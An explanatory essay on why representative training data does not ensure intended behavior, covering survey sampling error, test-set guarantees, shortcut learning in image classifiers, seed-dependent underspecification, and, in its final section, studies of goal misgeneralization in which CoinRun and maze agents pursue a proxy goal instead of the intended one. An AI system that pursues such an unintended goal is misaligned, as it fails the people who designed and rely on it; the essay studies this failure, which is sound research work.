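# Why representative training data does not guarantee intended learned behavior

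## What makes a sample representative, and how does a network learn from one?

A representative sample is a set of cases, taken from a much larger set, that can stand for the whole. Statisticians have argued since the 1890s about how to draw one and how far to trust it. Developers and regulators now often ask that training data, the examples from which a machine learning system learns its behavior, be representative too. They hope that a system trained on data that accurately reflects the world will behave as its designers intended. How far sampling theory supports that hope depends on how a neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, turns examples into behavior.

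Most cows in photographs stand on grass. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday pictures, where objects repeatedly appear in their characteristic settings. A faithful sample reproduces this pattern because it is real, and a network can then label nearly every cow correctly by detecting grass. Such a network can miss cows in other settings. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report that a commercial image-labeling service gave a cow on an alpine pasture the label "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

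A few photographs are weak evidence, so in the same paper Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The researchers trained a network on 13,553 images from ten locations. It mislabeled 19.06% of the animals in images taken at the same locations on other days and 41.04% at nine new locations, although the mix of species was similar.

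Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the two error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, which halved the gap between them in percentage points. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) found a similar effect on these data. Accuracy fell by roughly 30% at new locations with whole images and by about 15% with cropped ones. Background therefore explains a good part of the failure, but not all of it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that when CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, is tested on animals in unusual settings, viewpoint, scale and look-alike species also cause errors that earlier work had attributed to the background. Background still affects CLIP, however. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested it, without further training, on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. It was right 74.5% of the time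 on average, and 51.3% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background.

The camera-trap sample was very nearly representative of the ten training locations, but not of the region as a whole. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) concludes more generally that the word is meaningless until someone names the population.

### How a survey can miss the truth

The target population is all the cases that a survey or a model in use should get right. Researchers can rarely sample it directly, so they draw from a list called the sampling frame. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) gives a textbook example in which a city's households are the population, its phone book is the frame, and 100 numbers picked at random from the book are the sample.

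Suppose such a city has 10,000 adults, of whom 3,000, or 30%, cycle to work. The council wants to find out this percentage. Its phone book lists 8,000 adults, of whom 2,000 cycle. The 2,000 unlisted adults are younger, and half of them cycle. Even a perfect count of everyone in the book would give 25%. This mismatch between the frame (the phone book) and the population (all adults in the city) is called coverage error. It makes the estimate too low here because the people missing from the book are more likely to cycle than those in it.

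The council now draws 400 names at random and gets 108 cyclists, or 27%. Even a fair draw rarely matches the population's 25% exactly. The two-point difference is sampling error, which arises by chance because only part of the population was sampled. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the population share of cyclists and n is the number of people drawn. With p = 0.25 and n = 400, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Drawing four times as many names would halve it.

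Half of the 400 reply. Cyclists like the topic, so 72 of the 108 cyclists answer, compared with 128 of the 292 others. This nonresponse raises the share of cyclists to 36%. Finally, ten of the drivers who reply say that they cycle. This is measurement error, the difference between the recorded answer and the true one, which appears in training data as wrong labels. The council counts 82 cyclists among 200 replies and announces 41%, plus or minus 7 points. The true figure is well outside that range because the margin accounts only for chance.

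Real surveys have gone wrong in the same way. Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* describes how the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed ballots to 10 million people before the 1936 presidential election. The 2.4 million replies pointed to a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had written to everyone in its frame, so there was no sampling error. But the addresses came mainly from telephone directories and car registrations, which overrepresented the wealthy, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply.

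Getting more replies does not reliably make a sample more representative either. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, studied a Dutch survey whose response rate rose from 47.2% after one month to 59.7% after two. In the full sample, 15.0% of people had a parent born abroad. Among respondents the figure was 12.9% after the first month and 12.5% after the second, so the extra effort moved the estimate further from the full-sample figure. For this reason, survey designers try to reduce the combined error from all sources. Rao and Lohr (2025), in *Trends and directions in sample survey theory and methods*, describe the usual measure, mean squared error, which equals the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias from a bad sampling frame.

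### The miniature and Noah's ark

Even with all these errors under control, "representative" can mean several things. In a series of papers beginning in 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected uses of the term from newspapers, science and statistics. *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) summarizes the nine meanings they found, three of which are variants of the last one in this table.

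| Sense | What the writer means | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The data are good, on the writer's word | No evidence stands behind the claim |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing in the selection favored some cases over others | Nobody can show this for every variable |
| Miniature | Each group has the same share in the sample as in the population | The true shares are often unknown, and the groups multiply |
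| Typical or ideal case | One case can stand for a group | A case may be typical in one respect and odd in another |
| Coverage | Each group has at least one member in the sample, in any proportion | Estimates for the whole still need the true proportions |
| Vague term, made precise later | A description of the sampling method follows | Acceptable to Kruskal and Mosteller for random sampling only |

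Two of these senses matter most for training data: the miniature and coverage. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) compares the miniature to a model train set and coverage to Noah's ark.

Take a population of cow photographs in which 95% show a pasture and 5% show some other setting, and a budget of 100 photographs. A miniature has 95 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Coverage needs only one of each, so 99 and 1 would pass, and so would 50 and 50. The measures that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend bring out the conflict. To judge a miniature, one compares the shares in sample and population: the largest gap is zero for the 95/5 sample and 45 percentage points for the even split. To judge coverage, one can use the entropy of the sample,

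C(S) = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of group i. With logarithms to base 2 the 95/5 sample scores 0.29, and the even split scores 1, the highest possible value for two groups. The better a sample does on one measure, the worse it does on the other.

Which kind of sample is better depends on the purpose. Baltes and Ralph imagine a company where 90% of the developers are white and a researcher who wants to know how morale differs between white and other developers. It is sensible to pick ten from each group, even though this deliberately makes the sample unrepresentative in the miniature sense. Including more of the rare group also helps with the photographs. If a share within that group is near one half, estimating it from five pictures gives a standard error of 22 percentage points, while using fifty reduces the error to 7.

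The even split distorts the overall average, but reweighting the pictures can correct it. Suppose a labeling program is right on 90% of the pasture pictures and 30% of the others. Its accuracy on the population is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%, but the even sample gives 60%. Counting each pasture picture 1.9 times and each other picture 0.1 times brings the figure back to 87%. This works because the researcher knows each picture's probability of being sampled. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the idea to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who used "representative" to describe the sampling method, whereas others had looked for a representative sample. On that view, a lopsided sample is acceptable if the sampling method allows sound estimates.

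A random sample matches the population's proportions only on average. If a group makes up 5% of a population of photographs, a random draw of 100 misses it altogether with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and a draw of 20 misses it 36% of the time. No sample of ordinary size can match the population in every respect. Ochsner repeats a calculation with eight ordinary variables, including sex, region, occupation and income. Their combinations make 57,600 cells, so a sample would need at least 57,600 people to have one in each. Photographs vary in far more than eight ways, so anyone who claims that a sample matches its population has chosen which properties to match.

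Dataset makers mostly have coverage in mind. Among 108 papers that introduced new datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard counted 66 that appealed to coverage and 15 that appealed to the miniature (a paper could do both). Chasalow and Levy note that some researchers call a dataset representative when every subgroup has an equal share in it, which is nearly the opposite of a miniature. From here on, an unqualified "representative sample" means a miniature, whose proportions match the target population's apart from chance. "Coverage" means that every relevant part of the target population has some chance of appearing in the data, whatever its share.

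### From examples to behavior

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values as input and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with the labels in the training set.

Agreement needs a measure, the loss. A common choice for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a picture of a cow gets "cow" with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.11. With probability 0.1 it is 2.30. The average over n examples is

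L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, xᵢ for an image and yᵢ for its label. Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. For each parameter it computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then it shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the list of those slopes and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step.

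The formula contains images and labels, but not the reason a label is correct. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) explains that a camera-trap label applies to the whole picture without indicating which part matters, so classifiers pick up patterns in the background as well as in the animals. A feature, or cue, is any property of the input that a model can use for its prediction, such as grass or the outline of a cow. When either of these would lower the loss, what the model learns depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to produce some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but that the designers did not intend the model to use.

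Developers check the trained network on a test set, examples that they kept out of training. This shows them whether the network has merely memorized its training examples, but not whether it relies on a pattern that holds equally in both sets and fails elsewhere. Chasalow and Levy also stress this limit, and it applied to the test on the ten familiar camera locations.

Training often runs in stages. Beery and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labeled pictures, and continued training it on camera-trap images. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set that developers choose to shape behavior. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so the text itself provides the labels. Fine-tuning may then train the model to imitate sample answers,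 or it may use a reward, which is a score that a human or an automatic check gives to a whole answer. Training on reward makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model produces those answers itself, so nobody drew this part of the data as a sample beforehand.

Labels, losses and rewards stand in for the intended behavior, which is the rule the designers want the model to follow, including in cases the data do not contain. For the cow classifier, the rule is to answer "cow" when the picture shows a cow, whether on a pasture, a beach or the back of a truck.

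### Estimating a quantity, selecting a rule

In the cyclist example, the city's share of cyclists was already 30% before anyone used the phone book to draw a sample. A survey typically tries to estimate a figure like this. In Rao and Lohr's notation, the figure is a total, Y = Σ yᵢ, over all N members of the population. Each yᵢ has its value whether or not the survey reaches that person, so a second sample drawn in the same way estimates the same Y.

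Training selects a rule that gives an answer for every possible input, including inputs that no sample contained, and many different parameter settings may do well on the same examples. Suppose the photographs show cows, 95% of them on grass, and camels, 95% of them on sand. In a representative sample of 100, the rule "cow if there is grass" labels about 95 correctly, and the rule "cow if it has the shape of a cow" labels all 100 correctly. The sample shows how often each animal appears on its usual background, but these proportions don't determine which rule a network will learn. The network might learn the shape rule, some blend of the two, or the grass rule plus a memory of the five or so exceptions. In a sample of 20 with no exceptions, both rules fit perfectly, so the loss doesn't favor either.

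Testing, by contrast, is a survey. Once training has ended, the model's accuracy on the target population is fixed, and a tester who draws a good sample can estimate it with all the guarantees of sampling theory. Those guarantees apply to the accuracy of the learned rule, but not to why training produced that rule rather than another.

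## What does a representative sample guarantee about a trained model?

A random sample comes with a guarantee that a large but haphazard one lacks. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, put a number on the difference with a formula that holds for any sample, however it came about:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. If everyone had the same value, σ would be zero and one reply would be enough. The middle term depends on f, the share of the population in the sample (n/N), and shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. The first term, ρ, is the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between the quantity under study and a variable that is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else.

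In the cycling survey, the share of cyclists based on the replies was 36%, but the true share was 30%. f is 200/10,000, or 0.02, the middle term is √49 = 7, and σ is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.458. A correlation of only 0.019 therefore accounts for the whole six-point error. This correlation reflects the combined effect of gaps in the phone book, chance in the sampling and the cyclists' eagerness to reply. It doesn't include the effect of the ten drivers who claimed to cycle, because the formula assumes that the recorded answers are true.

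In a simple random sample, where every set of n people has the same chance of selection, ρ averages zero and its mean square is 1/(N−1). Its typical size is therefore 0.01 in a city of 10,000 and 0.0001 in a country of 100 million. This decrease is just large enough that pollsters who sample at random can ignore the population's size. When ρ comes from people's reluctance to answer, it does not shrink in this way. If ρ is 0.019 in both places, the error is 1.9 times a random sample's standard error in the city and about 190 times in the country.

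Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls from the final weeks together reached 1% of eligible voters, which is about 2.3 million responses. Data from a large national survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a plan to vote for Donald Trump. A correlation that small arises if Trump's supporters are 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond than everyone else. With f = 0.01 and an evenly split electorate, the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or −2.5 points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. The correct margin of error is therefore 5 points, but a calculation based on the number of responses would give 0.06.

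Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the variable that records whether a person is in the sample equals 1 for everyone in it. Meng could estimate ρ because the true vote was known after the election.

### Testing a finished model

The formula applies to a model's errors as well as to people's opinions. Suppose a trained model labels every photograph in a population, and each label is scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average score over the population is the model's error rate in use, and the average over the test set is its test error. The formula gives the gap between the two, with ρ as the correlation between a photograph's presence in the test set and the model's failure on it.

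Suppose the population is a million animal photographs and the model is wrong on 10% of them. A developer builds a test set of 10,000 from pictures people posted online. Photographers post their clearer shots, so a picture the model gets wrong has a 0.7% chance of inclusion, and one it gets right has slightly more than 1%. That makes ρ, the correlation between being included and being misclassified, about −0.01. The test error is 7%, and the 10,000 pictures estimate the model's error about as accurately as 100 random ones would. The same pictures might still be excellent for estimating how many photographs show cows, because, as Meng stresses, data quality is always relative to the question.

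If the developer draws the test pictures at random, the guarantee is strong. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 that Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, applies to prediction rules. Write L for a rule's error rate in the population and L̂ for its error rate on n random test cases. Then, for any margin ε,

P(|L − L̂| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), or about 1.36/√n. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the same formula for the interval around any measure that runs from 0 to 1. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 1.36 percentage points, so if a model errs on 8% of them, the interval for its true error rate runs from about 6.6% to 9.4%. Intervals built this way miss the true rate at most one time in twenty.

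The bound does not depend on the size of the population, the number of parameters in the model, or how the model was trained. It is often too cautious because it allows for the worst possible spread of errors. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) also uses a version that accounts for the observed spread. For a model that errs on 1% of 10,000 test cases, that version puts the upper limit about 0.26 percentage points above the test error, compared with 1.2 points for Hoeffding's bound.

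The bound requires that the test cases be random draws from the population in which the model will work, and that the rule be settled before anyone looks at those cases. (Drawing without replacement from a finite population is fine, as Seldin explains.) Developers break the second condition more easily than they may think. In one of Seldin's examples, someone tests a simple classifier, dislikes the result, trains a neural network and keeps it because it does better on the same test set. The test set was used to choose the network, so the network's score on it is biased. In practice the damage can be small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models which did better on a much-used test set also did better on a fresh one.

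### Why the training sample is different

Training starts after the sample is drawn and searches for a rule that makes few errors on those examples. Meng's formula still holds because it is an algebraic identity, but random drawing no longer keeps ρ near zero. Training removes errors inside the sample without necessarily removing them outside it, which creates a correlation between whether an example is in the sample and whether the model gets it wrong.

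Seldin gives the extreme example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Suppose the training sample is a random 1,000 of 2,000 students. A rule that memorizes the sample makes no errors on it but is wrong about half the time on the other 1,000, so its error over all 2,000 is about 25%. The formula gives ρ = −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. For a rule fixed in advance, a random draw of this size would typically give a ρ of about 0.02 in either direction. The sample is as representative as chance allows and its labels are all correct, but the training error is worthless as an estimate of the memorizing rule's error on all 2,000 students.

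Neural networks are flexible enough to fit labels that have no relation to the inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that several standard image networks reached zero training error on a training set with random labels, although their test error was no better than chance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that the same networks have low error on both the training and test sets when trained with the original labels. A training error near zero is therefore not enough to tell a very good model from a useless one.

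Theorists can account for training's selection of a rule by widening the margin for the upper limit on error. If training chooses among M rules, the margin becomes √(ln(M/δ)/2n), where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, going from one rule to a million raises the margin only from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. But a network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 32 million different settings, so the formula gives an upper limit on its error of more than 3,300%.

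Standard bounds on the error of deep networks often exceed 100%, according to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). Its proposed method does better, but the best bound it lists for the loss of GPT-2, an early language model, is 14.8 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes other meaningful bounds for language models. Researchers obtained these partly by compressing the models or making similar changes, so it is unclear how far the bounds apply to the original models. All of these bounds are on average loss, so even a perfect one would not identify the rule a network had learned.

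### Representative training

Survey statisticians have another way to get a guarantee from a sample that also trains the model. A statistics office knows a few facts about everyone in a population, measures an outcome in a sample, and wants a model to predict that outcome for everyone else. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, point out that if the office trains on the whole sample, it has no cases left for measuring the model's bias. So it trains on part of the sample and holds back the rest.

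Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, worked out when errors on the held-back part can stand in for errors on the rest of the population. Call the sample s, the part used for training s₁ and the part held back s₂. Let μ(xᵢ, s₁) be the prediction for unit i, whose known facts are xᵢ, by a model trained on s₁. The scheme gives representative training if, for every unit i,

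E[μ(xᵢ, s₁) | i ∈ s₂] = E[μ(xᵢ, s₁) | i ∉ s].

The average prediction for a unit over all possible draws must be the same whether the office held that unit back or never sampled it.

This holds for every possible learning algorithm provided that, for any unit outside the training set, the chance of being in the held-back part doesn't depend on which training set was drawn. For unit i, that chance must be (πᵢ − tᵢ)/(1 − tᵢ), where πᵢ is its chance of entering the sample and tᵢ is its chance of entering the training set. Learning that a unit was held back then gives no clue about which examples trained the model.

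Simple random sampling at both steps satisfies this condition. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four units, which could be photographs A, B, C and D. We draw two at random, then randomly choose one of them to train on and hold back the other. Whether A was held back or never drawn, the training picture is B, C or D with probability 1/3 each. The average prediction for A is therefore the same in both cases, whatever the algorithm does with its training picture. "Representative" here describes the method of drawing, as it did for Neyman, and not any single training set.

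The office then repeats the random split many times, averages the resulting predictions and subtracts the average error on the held-back units. Under simple random sampling, this makes the estimated population total unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true total over repeated samples, whether or not the model is correct. In a simulation that Barragán and colleagues describe, the outcome depended on two variables and the predictor used only one. Its estimates of the total still had less than half the mean squared error of the standard survey estimator, which weights the sampled values and uses no model.

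A total can be right while the individual predictions are wrong, because errors cancel. A program that labels every cow a camel and every camel a cow will count the cows correctly if there are equally many of each. Correcting the total for bias can even make individual labels less accurate. Zhang and colleagues treated 10,000 satellite images as a population, drew samples of 200 and estimated how many images showed coffee fields. Their model labeled each image by its five most similar examples. With one choice of features, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated share from −1.8 percentage points to −0.1. But the accuracy of the individual labels fell from 94.4% to 92.2%, because the correction pushed some predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1, and the researchers had to cut them off at those limits. With better features, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 98.7%.

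Zhang and colleagues leave to later work whether unbiased predictions for single units are possible in any sensible form. Design-based theory can already address individual predictions in another way. *Design-based individual prediction* (Zhang and Lee, 2023) develops a method for drawing inferences about unobserved individual prediction errors from the known sampling design. But these methods accept any algorithm, so theorems that hold for all algorithms can't distinguish one that looks at the cow from one that looks at the grass.

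Machine learning researchers have developed a similar correction, called prediction-powered inference. They use an already trained model to predict the outcome for a large set of cases, then correct its average error with a smaller labeled sample. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) identifies this method with the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have had since 1976. The earlier problem returns if the model's training data overlap with the labeled sample. A common remedy is cross-fitting, in which the predictions for each part of the sample come from a model trained on the other parts. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains how to adapt cross-fitting to surveys.

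### Ten conflict cases in 10,000

In the cow and camel example, if the background matches the animal in 99.9% of photographs, the other 0.1% show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. These are conflict cases, examples on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. A random test set of 10,000 photographs would contain about ten of them. A model that classifies by background alone would get those wrong and everything else right, so it would score about 99.9%.

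The guarantee holds here. Hoeffding's bound puts the model's true accuracy at 98.5% or higher, and it is in fact 99.9%. A second model that recognized the animals by shape and missed ten blurred pictures, none of them a conflict case, would get the same score and the same interval. But in a population where half the pictures were conflict cases, the background rule would score 50%, while the shape rule would still score about 99.9% if blurred pictures were no more common.

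A model that was right on half of all conflict cases would fail all ten pictures only about once in a thousand tests, so ten failures are good evidence of a shortcut, provided the developer thinks to sort the errors by background. Ten pictures are too few to measure accuracy precisely. To estimate accuracy on conflict cases to within 5 points, Hoeffding's bound requires 738 of them, which means collecting about 738,000 random photographs. Searching specifically for photographs of cows on beaches is far less work. A random test set of 1,000 photographs also has a 37% chance of containing no conflict cases, and a model that relies on the background would then score 100%.

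A representative training set of 10,000 likewise has about ten conflict cases, so the background rule fits 99.9% of its labels. As with the smaller sample of cows and camels, the proportions do not settle which rule the network learns. (This is a case of underspecification, in which many rules fit the data about equally well.)

Similarly, a low overall error can hide a high error in a rare group, whether or not the model uses a shortcut. If a model's overall error is e and a group makes up a share q of the population, the error within the group can be as high as e/q. With an overall error of 1%, the error could be 50% in a group that makes up 2% of the population, and 100% in one that makes up 1%. The sample may also contain too few members of the group for the model to learn from. Gorriz notes that when developers split a small sample for training and testing, a rare subpopulation can be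 missing from the training part.

The guarantee does not cover populations other than the one sampled. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically even though both are in English. The camera-trap network did worse at new locations for the same general reason. Reweighting the test results can account for a known change in the groups' proportions, but not for a group missing from the sample.

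### When a low average error is enough

These problems don't matter to someone who only wants a low average error or an accurate total. A ministry that needs to know the total area planted with coffee can use a model that mislabels individual fields, provided the errors cancel out. Zhang and colleagues observe that official statistics always require estimates for the population but only sometimes require labels for its members. Someone sorting holiday photographs may likewise be content with 99.9% accuracy and not care whether the program detects cows or grass. The sampling guarantee covers nearly everything these users intended, as long as the kinds of photographs don't change.

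That last condition is often in dispute. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists critics' complaints about ranking models by test score, including that models come to exploit artifacts of the data and that benchmark results often fail to carry over to the real world. A test set drawn at random from the population the model will be used on would answer the second complaint. But many benchmarks are convenience samples, and nobody knows ρ for these.

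Errors can also differ greatly in cost. Seldin describes a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where each call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire is then 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm, so the owner should average the costs of errors rather than count all errors equally. The theory still applies, but rare events now dominate the result. Even if 10,000 random test cases include no missed fire, the true rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, missed fires would cost an average of 900 kroner per case, nearly half the cost of calling the brigade every time.

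## Why can networks trained on the same data learn different rules?

Training involves chance even when the data stay fixed. A program gives the network's parameters random starting values and shuffles the examples, and both depend on a number called the seed. Researchers can retrain a network changing only the seed to see how much its behavior varies.

A model with two parameters shows why it might. Suppose that its inputs are b for background and s for shape, each +1 if it points to a cow and −1 if it points to a camel. The model computes

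output = w_b × b + w_s × s

and answers "cow" if the output is positive. In the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so b and s always match. The output then equals the label (+1 or −1) whenever w_b + w_s = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at each step, because b and s are equal in every example, so the difference between the weights never changes. From starting values of w_b = 0.3 and w_s = −0.1, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting values gives 0.3 and 0.7 instead. Both models have zero loss. But for a cow on sand, the first outputs −0.4 and answers "camel", while the second outputs 0.4 and answers "cow".

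A deep network can fit the same training data with many different settings of its weights. Some of these settings are equivalent, since swapping two internal units along with their connections leaves every output the same. Others compute different functions, and their outputs may differ only on inputs unlike the training data.

### Same test score, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from cases where the most accurate model for the data doesn't follow the intended rule. In one such case, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so the most accurate model for those images would have to use them. Under underspecification, the intended rule scores as well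 as any other on held-out data from the same source, but other rules match its score, so the test can't identify it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed between copies. They then ran stress tests, which check a model on deliberately altered or unusual inputs.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 runs |
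|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread in scores was more than twenty times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and a model's score on ordinary images hardly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. The spread in overall scores was smaller on ObjectNet, but two models chosen from the 50 disagreed on about half of its pictures, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones. The same study included ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test.

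An earlier language experiment found a much wider spread. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 models from one pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of its examples.

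The researchers then used sentence pairs that require some grammar to judge. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that looks only for shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs, where guessing would give 50%. The runs were fairly consistent on five of the test's six broad categories and diverged on the sixth, which contains the swaps.

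*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research that found these 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. The groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

### Newer language models

Later experiments on newer models also find variation between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored either 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmful answers, depending on the fine-tuning seed. Fine-tuning made every model in the experiment more harmful, but the size of the increase varied between seeds.

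Some of the variation in test scores between runs is sampling error from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT. Their error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true error rates was only 0.21. For the larger version, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A confidence interval around one model's test score does not apply to other models trained the same way.

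Pretraining seeds matter too. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, without giving the coordinates. The models' final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

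On new examples of that kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing the runs with the lowest pretraining loss would not have helped much, because only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best.

### The coin at the end of the level

Different seeds can also lead to the same unintended rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that choose actions to earn reward) to play a video game called CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

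When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The reward was correct throughout. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may have come from better dodging rather than from partly learning to seek coins, since the trained agent continued right past the coin when it missed it.

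The rule "go to the wall at the end" would also have earned full reward in training. The researchers made the wall permeable to separate this rule from "go right", and the agent ran on through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the component that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had generalized differently from the same levels.

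The agents learned to go right consistently across seeds, whereas the BERT models' behavior varied. The training levels did not favor "go right" over "get the coin", so the agreement must have come from the runs' shared inductive bias. Agreement between runs therefore does not by itself show that the data determined the rule.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and higher shares helped more. Every test level had a randomly placed coin, so a training set with only 2% of such levels was very unrepresentative of the test levels. It still covered these cases, and in this game that was nearly enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the conflict cases need not span the whole range of coin positions either. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level also found coins elsewhere.

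The share of training examples needed to distinguish the intended rule from an unintended one varies by task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three maze games. In one, a mouse must find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of training levels. In another game, where the cheese is usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach agents to seek the cheese rather than the dish.

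Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when only a small share of levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two goals require different actions in a share α of the levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible reward, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce this agent. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on inductive bias.

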